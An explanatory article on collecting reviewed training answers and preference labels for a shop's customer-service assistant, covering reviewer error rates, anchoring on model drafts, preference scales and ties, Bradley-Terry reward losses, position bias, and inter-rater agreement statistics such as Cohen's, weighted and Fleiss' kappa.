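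Two people who see the same suggestion are not independent checks, because a wrong suggestion can mislead them both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that suggests how strong this influence can be. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to real clinics, let alone to a shop.

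### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and published results are both higher and lower. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. A reviewer could similarly miss that an answer about returns leaves out the need for a receipt.

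Reviewers did much worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reports that only one physician sent no erroneous replies. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

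If those figures mean that physicians caught about 30% of errors, a reviewer like them would reduce the shop's defective share only from 10% to about 7.6%. The exercise was small and no real patient depended on it, but the physicians were experts checking work in their own field. They may have done worse than the people who checked dictated notes because errors were rarer. A reviewer who has just read five good drafts may be less alert than an editor who finds a mistake in most notes and expects one in the next.

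The shop can measure its own catch rate by planting drafts with known faults among the ordinary ones and counting how many each reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 40 out of 50 probably has a true catch rate between 67% and 89%. The same test gives a rough check on independence. If two reviewers each miss 10 of the 50, they should have only about two misses in common by chance, so a much higher number suggests that they tend to miss the same kinds of fault. The test can't reveal faults that the shop doesn't recognise.

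### Whether drafts anchor the people who edit them

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first option one sees. A reviewer who starts from a model's draft may keep wording or a conclusion that they would never have produced alone. Most recent studies find this effect, although few concern training answers directly.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on wording. In this preregistered study, 81 people wrote some personal texts alone, such as wedding vows or an apology, and edited model-written drafts of other texts until they sounded right. A program then compared the styles. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards each person's own style, but they stayed much closer to the model's. The edited texts were also more like one another than the texts people wrote alone. Even so, participants tended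 to feel that the edited texts represented them.

A shop has less reason to care about personal style, unless it wants its assistant to sound like its staff. Target answers that staff edit from a model's drafts may still sound like the model.

Errors can survive editing too. Do and colleagues had 30 novices write audio descriptions of videos for blind people, both from scratch and from AI drafts of differing quality. Better drafts saved time and effort, and the novices deleted and rewrote more when the drafts were worse. But the existing wording could influence their edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

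The largest experiment in this group used suggested labels instead of draft answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community discussions. When people worked alone, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by at least three out of five people. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. People marked one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, 4 times in 200 quotations without suggestions and 19 times with them. People who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster.

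Crowdworkers on a subjective task are probably easier to sway than a shop's staff checking a returns policy, and some of the suggestions may have been good ideas people would otherwise have missed. But the result shows why a high approval rate for model-written drafts is weak evidence that the drafts are right.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a study of 10,679 real replies to patients, in which physicians kept the pleasantries from AI drafts but made substantive edits. This suggests that experts treat tone and content differently. The study doesn't contradict the simulation with planted errors, since a physician can make several substantive edits and still miss an important error.

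In the same study, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors found writing answers from scratch cumbersome, but editing meant searching long drafts for problems, and one doctor complained of "a maze of information". *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians and concluded that editing a reply may take longer than writing one. Reviewers should therefore be free to discard a long and doubtful draft and start again.

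A simple precaution against anchoring is to have people judge first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, showed annotators a model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement. In routine work the annotators' labels were usually right, but they often missed about half of the cases that deserved a label, and the model was still useful because it found some of these. If the shop's reviewer wrote "No: opened, 14-day limit, day 20" before seeing any draft, Answer B would stand out at once.

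A second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict either. The evidence comes from AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model an earlier score, along with details of previous attempts, blocked 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. It also turned about 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones. People may react less strongly, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

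### Small reviewed sets and large unreviewed ones

Review is slow, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between fewer checked answers and many more unchecked ones. Meta chose the smaller set for Llama 2, stopping at 27,540 examples. Touvron and colleagues set aside millions of third-party examples, used answers from their own vendors' annotators instead, and saw notably better results.

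Meta changed more than the amount of review, so this is weaker evidence that quality beats quantity than is often assumed. The third-party examples were also less diverse and less suited to conversation. Touvron and colleagues found that, even with review, data from different vendors could produce markedly different models. When they compared 180 human-written answers with ones from the newly trained model, the model's were often just as good, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them.

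For *COIG-CQIA*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected 45,173 Chinese examples from 18 sources and had people re-examine all of them and correct them where necessary. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on this set and on equally large samples from five other datasets. The model trained on the full reviewed set averaged 73.1, slightly below the 73.8 achieved with the best of the other datasets. Training on a more balanced selection from the reviewed set gave 74.8. Complete human review therefore produced at most a small gain over the best alternative, and only after the team had also adjusted the mix of examples.

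The choice of material made a much larger difference. On a test of assistant tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model scored 83.5 after training on 240 examples from a forum devoted to jokes and logical traps, compared with 68.7 after training on the full set. After training on 1,876 how-to guides, it scored 30.2, well below its score of 53.7 without any such training. People had reviewed all of this material. Liang and colleagues attribute the low score to the guides' lack of variety. The advantage of the 240 examples almost disappeared with a different model (42.7 against 41.9), so they are not a reliable guide to building a small dataset.

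Careful human work is also of limited use when it doesn't demonstrate the skill the developer wants. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), researchers had language models edit human-written solutions to add signs of step-by-step reasoning. Training on the edited solutions only raised a model to the level of one that had not learned to reason that way.

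None of these experiments isolates the effect of review. That would require training one model on unreviewed drafts and another on the same drafts after review, at equal cost. Until someone does this for customer service answers, the shop has good reason to check every target, because fine-tuning would teach its assistant B's false "yes" as readily as a correct "no". It should choose the questions with equal care, because a thousand approved answers about opened headphones would teach the assistant very little about a gift without a receipt.

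## Comparing two answers

Besides approved targets, the shop needs preference labels. For each comparison, a reviewer sees the customer's message, the returns policy and two answers side by side. The answers are in random order, without the name of the model that wrote each one. The reviewer picks the better answer, records how much better it is and writes a short reason.

### Seven options and no tie

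When Nvidia built HelpSteer2-Preference, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, it published its instructions for a task like this, with some of the examples. Reviewers had seven options: three strengths of preference for each answer, and one for pairs in which neither answer is valid (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025).

| Score | Option | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| −3 or 3 | Response 1 (or 2) is much better | Only one answer is correct, or only one follows all the instructions |
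| −2 or 2 | Response 1 (or 2) is better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| −1 or 1 | Response 1 (or 2) is slightly better | Both do equally well on instructions and correctness, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| −100 | Neither response is valid | Neither answer follows the instructions or is correct |

The last option is for serious failures. In the example given to reviewers, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and both answers are wrong by several hours.

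These rules make the headphones pair hard to rate, because each answer should be "much better" than the other. Answer A is the only correct one, and Answer B is the only one that keeps to two sentences. The guidelines rank following instructions above correctness, and a reviewer who took that ranking literally would choose B. The card from the shop ranks accuracy first, so the shop's reviewers can record A as much better.

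Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make reviewers choose and look more closely at small differences. A reviewer who still finds no difference should prefer the shorter answer or, if the lengths are equal, use their own judgement.

The drawback is that a score of "slightly better" no longer shows whether an answer has a small advantage or is merely shorter. A reward model trained on many such labels may learn to favour short answers, even though the reviewers thought the answers were equally good. Some reviewers resisted the rule. About 8% of the written reasons named no winner, and some of these called the answers equal.

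The reasons averaged about 100 words. They are useful for checking labels. If a reviewer writes "B gives the wrong return period," the shop knows the reviewer didn't choose A for its length. The reasons were less useful for training. Models trained to write a reason before the verdict picked the better answer less often than models trained to give only the verdict. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed format.

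### The case for allowing ties

When a reviewer has no preference between two answers, recording a tie shows that a reward model should give them similar scores. Allowing ties also keeps guesses out of the "slightly better" labels. Yet Buyl and colleagues note that few human preference datasets let reviewers express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two answers.

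Reviewers use the option to call a tie when they have it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about them, and the other was not. They marked 148 of 821 pairs (18%) as "about the same", although the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which had no such option, preferences averaged zero in 22% of tasks because reviewers chose opposite sides. The two projects used different material, so the similar figures may be a coincidence, but a forced choice seems to turn at least some ties into disagreements.

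One objection to allowing ties is that reviewers may use them to avoid hard decisions. This may have happened to Lv and colleagues, whose ties clustered on borderline pairs until they removed the option. Giving reviewers another option partly solves this. The interface in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one button for a tie and another for "Both bad / cannot judge", and reviewers don't have to force a preference. The shop should split the second button, because "both bad" means that the assistant needs a better answer, while "cannot judge" means that the pair needs a different reviewer.

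When Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, reviewers had to choose a winner but could mark it as only "negligibly better/unsure", according to Touvron and colleagues. Later users can see which answer won and when not to put much trust in the choice. When Meta compared its finished models with competitors, it did let reviewers answer "about the same".

Allowing ties seems better for the shop. Its card already defines a tie as a pair of answers that don't differ on any criterion, so a reviewer can't easily use the option to avoid thinking.

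### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, but reviewers only say which answer they prefer. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that reviewers' choices are a noisy reflection of it. Lambert gives two equivalent forms. The first is

P(A beats B) = p_A ÷ (p_A + p_B)

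where P(A beats B) is the probability that a reviewer prefers A, and p_A and p_B are the strengths of the two answers, which must be positive. Reward models produce scores that can be any number, positive or negative. If r_A and r_B are the scores, each strength is e raised to the power of the score (e is about 2.718), and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

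The symbol σ is shorthand for this function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop's reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so A's chance of winning is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or about 73%. As in supervised fine-tuning, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. If 73 out of 100 reviewers preferred A, the score gap that minimizes the total penalty would be the natural logarithm of 73 ÷ 27, or about 1.

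The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as any other pair one point apart, so a high score doesn't show that an answer is acceptable. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave test answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and they warn that a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Touvron and colleagues, however, found that their reward scores rose in line with reviewers' ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale. A score may therefore reflect absolute quality in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, so the shop shouldn't use a score as a pass mark for targets.

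The gap also measures how consistently reviewers choose an answer, not how much the choice matters. If every reviewer prefers the shorter of two correct replies, but a third of them overlook a serious error in another pair, the model would learn a gap of about 0.7 for the serious error and a much larger one for the trivial difference in length.

The basic formula doesn't allow for ties either. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions that do, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). In Davidson's version, the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two winning probabilities, so ties are most common between equally strong answers. If equally strong answers tie a third of the time, then for the scores above, A wins about 51% of the time, B wins about 19%, and they tie about 30% of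 the time.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that a model that allows for ties captured preferences better in experiments. But the researchers had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test it on, because collecting one is slow and expensive.

### How training uses the strength of a preference

The basic penalty ignores whether a reviewer marked the winner as "slightly better" or "much better". Two variants use this information. Let r_w be the score of the winning answer, r_l the score of the losing one, and m the strength of the preference, which in HelpSteer2-Preference is 1, 2 or 3. Then

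basic loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

margin loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(r_w − r_l)

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap before calculating the penalty, so a much better answer needs a larger gap to get the same low penalty. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the penalty by m, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of the same pair labeled "slightly better".

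They calculated what each method does when a reviewer has marked the winner as much better (m = 3).

| Gap predicted by the reward model | Basic loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right winner, large gap) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (right winner, small gap) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong winner, small gap) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 (wrong winner, large gap) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

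The main difference is in the second row, where the model picks the right winner but the margin loss still penalises it quite heavily because the gap is too small. The scaled loss reserves large penalties for wrong winners.

On RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, the models trained with the basic and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. For each method, Wang and colleagues reported the saved version of the model that did best on RewardBench itself, so a difference of about one point is only modest evidence that the scaled loss is better. Nvidia kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference.

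Touvron and colleagues at Meta also saw only small gains from the margin. They tried margins of up to 1 and up to 3. The larger margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but overall accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can affect the assistant's later training because some training methods are sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

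Giving strong preferences more weight makes sense because weak ones contain more mistakes. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of 46 pairs with a strong preference but only 17 of 29 with a slight one.

Weighting by strength works only if reviewers mean the same thing by "much better". For HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied the reviewers for general, science and coding tasks, and another supplied those for tasks in other languages. Wang and colleagues found that the first company's reviewers most often chose "better", while the second's gave more hedged judgements. The companies may have trained their reviewers differently, or the tasks in other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. If the reviewers' training was the cause, the scaled loss would give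 one group's labels up to twice the weight of the other's for the same difference in quality. The shop can reduce this problem by putting a worked example of each strength on its card.

### What happened as Llama 2 improved

Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 show how much harder the work becomes when both answers are close. Over 14 weekly batches, reviewers wrote prompts and compared answers from two versions of the model, producing more than 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues then tested how often a reward model picked the same winner as the reviewer. These are the results for helpfulness with the basic loss:

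| Reviewer's label | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% |
| Better | 66.9% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model learned almost nothing that helped with the closest pairs. The labels may explain this, since reviewers also agreed with one another less on close pairs. If their choices there are nearly random, even a perfect reward model can't predict them much better than guessing. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the assistant.

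The share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels also grew sharply over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that better models gave reviewers two answers of similarly high quality. Meta had asked reviewers to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, but the answers still became harder to tell apart. A developer that makes reviewers pick one answer will therefore probably collect more guesses as its assistant improves. It could respond by having reviewers focus on questions that the assistant still gets wrong.

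Another limit of comparisons is that the preferred answer can still be unsafe. For the safety data, reviewers recorded whether each answer was safe as well as which one they preferred. In 35% of these comparisons, the preferred answer was unsafe.

### Whether the order of the answers matters

In HelpSteer2-Preference, reviewers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With about 9,000 tasks, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that reviewers may favour the answer they read last.

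Most of the gap comes from "slightly better" labels, where the second answer led 18.5% to 14.8%. Reading order would probably affect close decisions like these the most, but a small difference in quality could produce the same pattern.

The helpfulness ratings suggest that reviewers preferred the second answer more often because of its quality. Reviewers rated each answer separately before comparing the two, and the second was rated higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first, almost the same imbalance as in the comparisons. However, reviewers could already see both answers when they rated them, so reading order could have influenced the ratings too.

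In a cleaner test, reported in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had participants compare pairs of answers and, at a different time and in a different order, rate the same answers one by one. In the comparisons, the first answer won 43% of the time and the second 37%. The answers shown first in the comparisons also received more top marks when rated alone (23% against 16%), so quality is a more likely explanation here than position. The result is also evidence against a strong general tendency to favour the last answer.

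The average preference in HelpSteer3-Preference was almost exactly zero, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of low position bias. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because better answers in one position could cancel out a bias towards the other.

Showing each pair in both orders tests whether the order affects the verdict. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested an AI judge on political science questions, points out that results from a single order can't separate a position effect from a real difference between the two sets of answers. Swapping the order changed about 9% of that judge's verdicts. With human reviewers, a different person should judge the swapped pair, since the first reviewer may remember it.

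A developer can then estimate the effect. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting AI judges, notes that the Bradley-Terry model can include the order of the answers. In its simplest form, this adds one number, b, to the gap between the scores:

P(first beats second) = σ(r_first − r_second + b)

A positive b favours the first answer, and a negative b favours the second. If position caused the whole imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference, b would be about −0.13. Answer A's 73% chance of beating B would then become about 70% when A came first and 76% when it came second.

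An effect of this size would rarely change the label when one answer is clearly better. But if the shop always showed its new model's answers second, the new model would seem slightly better than it is. Random order prevents the errors from consistently favouring one model, though it doesn't make any single label more accurate.

### Whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings

Developers often prefer comparisons to numerical scores because they expect reviewers to agree more often. This is plausible, since two reviewers may give the same answer a 3 and a 4 out of 5 but still agree on which of two answers is better.

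Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this belief on 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They recruited 33 computer science students and had two of them judge each pair. Each student rated answers individually from 1 to 5 and compared the same answers in pairs, choosing "none" 20% of the time. To compare the two methods, the researchers worked out which answer in each pair the student's ratings favoured.

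| Agreement between students | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Score, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Which answer is better, corrected for chance | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Which answer is better, uncorrected | 54% | 59% |

In the first two rows, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither method has a clear advantage, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons give better data.

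Even for the same student, ratings and direct comparison led to the same verdict on a pair only 60% of the time. Pairs that caused strong disagreement under one method mostly didn't under the other. This suggests that a developer can't simply replace one kind of label with the other.

The study doesn't prove that the two methods are equally reliable in general. The researchers deliberately kept their instructions vague and never defined "quality", so students may have disagreed about what to look for under both methods. Reviewers who share a rubric might benefit more from comparisons.

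HelpSteer2-Preference offers some evidence for comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, reviewers still showed an overall preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate answers that a five-point scale can't. This is probably right, but the figure may overstate the benefit. Reviewers had no tie option and had to choose the shorter answer if all else was equal, so some of these preferences may come from that rule.

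The training results are more convincing. Wang and colleagues turned the old ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, then used DPO to train one assistant on those pairs and another on the real comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and corrects for length, the assistant trained on ratings scored 32.6 and the one trained on comparisons scored 40.4. The comparisons evidently contained useful information that the ratings lacked.

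Ratings can work as well as comparisons for training a reward model. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, so the two seem to complement each other.

Studies outside text conversations have found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The rating scale may explain some of this gap, since it had only five scores to separate 50 paintings of one type. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people who judged image captions were also faster and more consistent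 when they made comparisons. Yang and colleagues' lawyers likewise ranked documents better by comparing them than by scoring them against rubrics.

Zhao and colleagues also used the ratings, because comparisons put the paintings in order but couldn't show how good any of them was. They set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. The shop likewise needs to know whether the preferred answer is good enough to send.

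The shop can get both kinds of information from one task. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, reviewers first scored each answer against written criteria, then compared only the answers with identical scores, and could mark them as the same. The shop's reviewers could likewise check each answer against the card and compare those with identical results. The repaired headphones answer and the warmer one get the same results on the card, so the comparison would separate them.

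## Calculating agreement between reviewers

One reviewer may prefer the warmer reply about the headphones and another the plainer one. To find out how often its reviewers differ, the shop has two of them, Mina and Joe, judge the same items without seeing each other's labels. The simplest measure of the result is raw agreement:

raw agreement = items that both reviewers gave the same label ÷ all items that both judged

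The raw agreement rate is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, which is especially frequent when one label is much more common than the other. Chance-corrected measures try to subtract that agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose Mina and Joe each judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Joe chooses the first answer | Joe chooses the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina chooses the first answer | 40 | 15 | 55 |
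| Mina chooses the second answer | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Mina and Joe agree on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. Mina picked the first answer in 55% of pairs and Joe in 50%. If they had chosen at random at those same rates, both would have picked the first answer in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of pairs and the second in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, so they would have agreed on 50% of pairs by chance.

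Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, relates these two figures. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

For Mina and Joe, that is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Chance alone would have left 50 percentage points of agreement to gain, and they gained 25 of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With more than two labels, P_e is still the sum, over all labels, of one reviewer's share multiplied by the other's. (The same formula can compare one reviewer's labels with their own earlier ones.)

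### What happens when one label is rare

Mina and Joe also check 100 drafts against the card. Most of the drafts are good, so both reviewers approve nearly all of them.

| | Joe approves | Joe rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina approves | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Mina rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement is now much higher, at 92%, but kappa falls to about 0.29. Two people who each approved 94% of drafts at random would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.72% of them. Mina and Joe's agreement is 3.28 points above that, out of a possible 11.28, and kappa is the ratio of those two numbers.

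The low figure reflects a real problem with the rejections. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend calculating agreement on each label separately:

agreement on a label = 2 × items where both used it ÷ (2 × items where both used it + items where only one did)

For rejections, this gives 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33%. Mina and Joe made 12 rejections between them, and only 4 were of drafts the other had also rejected. For approvals, the figure is 96%.

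Kappa is low because it depends heavily on the rarer label. Throughout the next table, raw agreement is 92%, and of the 8 drafts Mina and Joe disagree on, Mina alone approves 4 and Joe alone approves 4. Only the mix of approvals and rejections changes.

| Both approve | Both reject | Agreement on rejections | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 71 | 21 | 84% | 0.79 |
| 86 | 6 | 60% | 0.56 |
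| 90 | 2 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 92 | 0 | 0% | −0.04 |

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of agreement measures, shows algebraically that when two reviewers use a rare label equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one reviewer's rare labels that the other reviewer also gave. Artstein and Poesio consider this justified, because reviewers who label indiscriminately can also reach high agreement when one label dominates. Only agreement on the rare label shows whether reviewers can tell the two kinds of item apart.

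Kappa can be 0 even when reviewers agree on almost every item. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants correctly choose between applying a user's stored preference and setting it aside. Two annotators judged, among other things, whether each of 200 pairs of situations from the test made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995), so kappa was exactly 0.

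On another question, one annotator accepted 397 of 400 situations and the other accepted 394, but they never rejected the same one. They agreed 97.75% of the time, just under the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.01. On a third question, both accepted every situation, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. By contrast, the annotators also judged whether the preference applied, which it did in about half the situations by design. They agreed on 99.25% of those judgments, and kappa was 0.985.

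Almost none of the 200 pairs needed rejecting, so a kappa of 0 doesn't mean that the two annotators were careless. There were too few bad pairs to test whether both would recognise the same ones.

Kowalska and colleagues found a less extreme case in veterinary medicine. Two examiners decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but only one of those 53 agreements was a rejection, and kappa was 0.18. They agreed on 57 of 58 right eyes (98%), with a kappa of 0.91. When the researchers rearranged the left-eye results to make approvals and rejections about equally common, keeping the number of disagreements at seven, kappa rose to 0.77. It would therefore be a mistake to compare kappas from two datasets without checking how common each label was.

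Some statisticians consider this sensitivity a defect and have proposed replacements. One, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.84 for the shop's approvals. Another, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that Cohen's kappa starts to drop noticeably once one label makes up more than about 60% of the items, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

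These measures address a reasonable complaint, since most of the shop's approvals may well be right, but they can rise when a reviewer stops reading. Suppose Joe approves everything without reading it, while Mina still rejects six drafts. Raw agreement rises from 92% to 94%, the adjusted kappa rises to 0.88, and AC1 rises to 0.94, while Cohen's kappa drops to 0. The shop pays reviewers to catch bad drafts, so it should keep Cohen's kappa and report agreement on rejections alongside it.

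### Small and large disagreements

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which is too crude for strengths of preference. Suppose the shop uses Nvidia's scores from −3 to 3 and adds 0 for a tie, which makes a seven-point scale. Two reviewers who give 3 and 2 nearly agree, but kappa counts their disagreement the same as one between 3 and −3.

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that allows for degrees of disagreement:

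weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts according to its weight. A linear weight is the difference between the two scores divided by 6, the largest possible difference on this scale. A quadratic weight is the square of that fraction.

| Mina's score | Joe's score | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
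| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Under quadratic weights, the largest disagreement counts 36 times as much as the smallest. If two reviewers each give 40 scores of 3, 20 of 2 and 40 of −3 across 100 comparisons, and agree on 80 of them, ordinary kappa is 0.69 regardless of which scores they disagree on. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.99 if all 20 disagreements are between 3 and 2, but 0.54 if they are all between 3 and −3.

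As the third row of the table of weights shows, a 1 from Mina and a −1 from Joe count as no greater a disagreement than a 3 and a 1, even though only the first pair disagrees about which answer is better. For training a reward model, the winner usually matters more than the strength of the preference, so the shop should also calculate ordinary kappa on the winner alone.

An option such as "neither response is valid" isn't a point on the scale. Nvidia codes it as −100, and if someone enters that number into the formula, a few such labels will outweigh every other disagreement. It's better to measure agreement on validity separately, as a yes-or-no question.

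### More than two reviewers and missing judgements

Three reviewers may agree only partly, so raw agreement needs a definition. Suppose three reviewers check ten drafts. They unanimously approve six, unanimously reject one, and split on the other three, with a majority for approval twice and for rejection once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines raw agreement as the share of items on which all annotators agree, which is 70% here. Fleiss' kappa uses the share of pairs of reviewers who agree. In each split draft, one of the three pairs agrees, so the average over the ten drafts is (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 10 = 80%.

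In symbols, if n reviewers judge each item and n_ij of them give item i the label j, then

agreement on item i = sum over labels of n_ij(n_ij − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Fleiss' kappa averages this over all items to get P_o. To get P_e, it pools all the reviewers' labels, squares each label's share of the total and adds the squares. The ten drafts received 23 approvals and 7 rejections, so P_e is (23 ÷ 30)² + (7 ÷ 30)² = 0.642. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.80 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) = 0.44.

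Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older measure that also pools the reviewers' labels, rather than Cohen's kappa. The difference matters when one reviewer is stricter than another. Suppose Mina approves 90 of 100 drafts and Joe only 60, and they agree on 55 approvals and 5 rejections. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own approval rate and comes out at 0.05. Fleiss' kappa uses their pooled rate, which counts the difference in strictness against them, and comes out at −0.07.

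Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a small shared sample has to represent a large dataset in which each item gets only one reviewer. Most of the shop's labels will come from a single reviewer, so the shop needs to know whether a draft would get the same label no matter who reviewed it. Joe's strictness should therefore lower the score. Artstein and Poesio add that the two kinds of measure usually differ little, and that the difference shrinks as the number of reviewers grows.

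Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of judgements for every item. In practice someone is ill or skips a question, and some items end up with fewer. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

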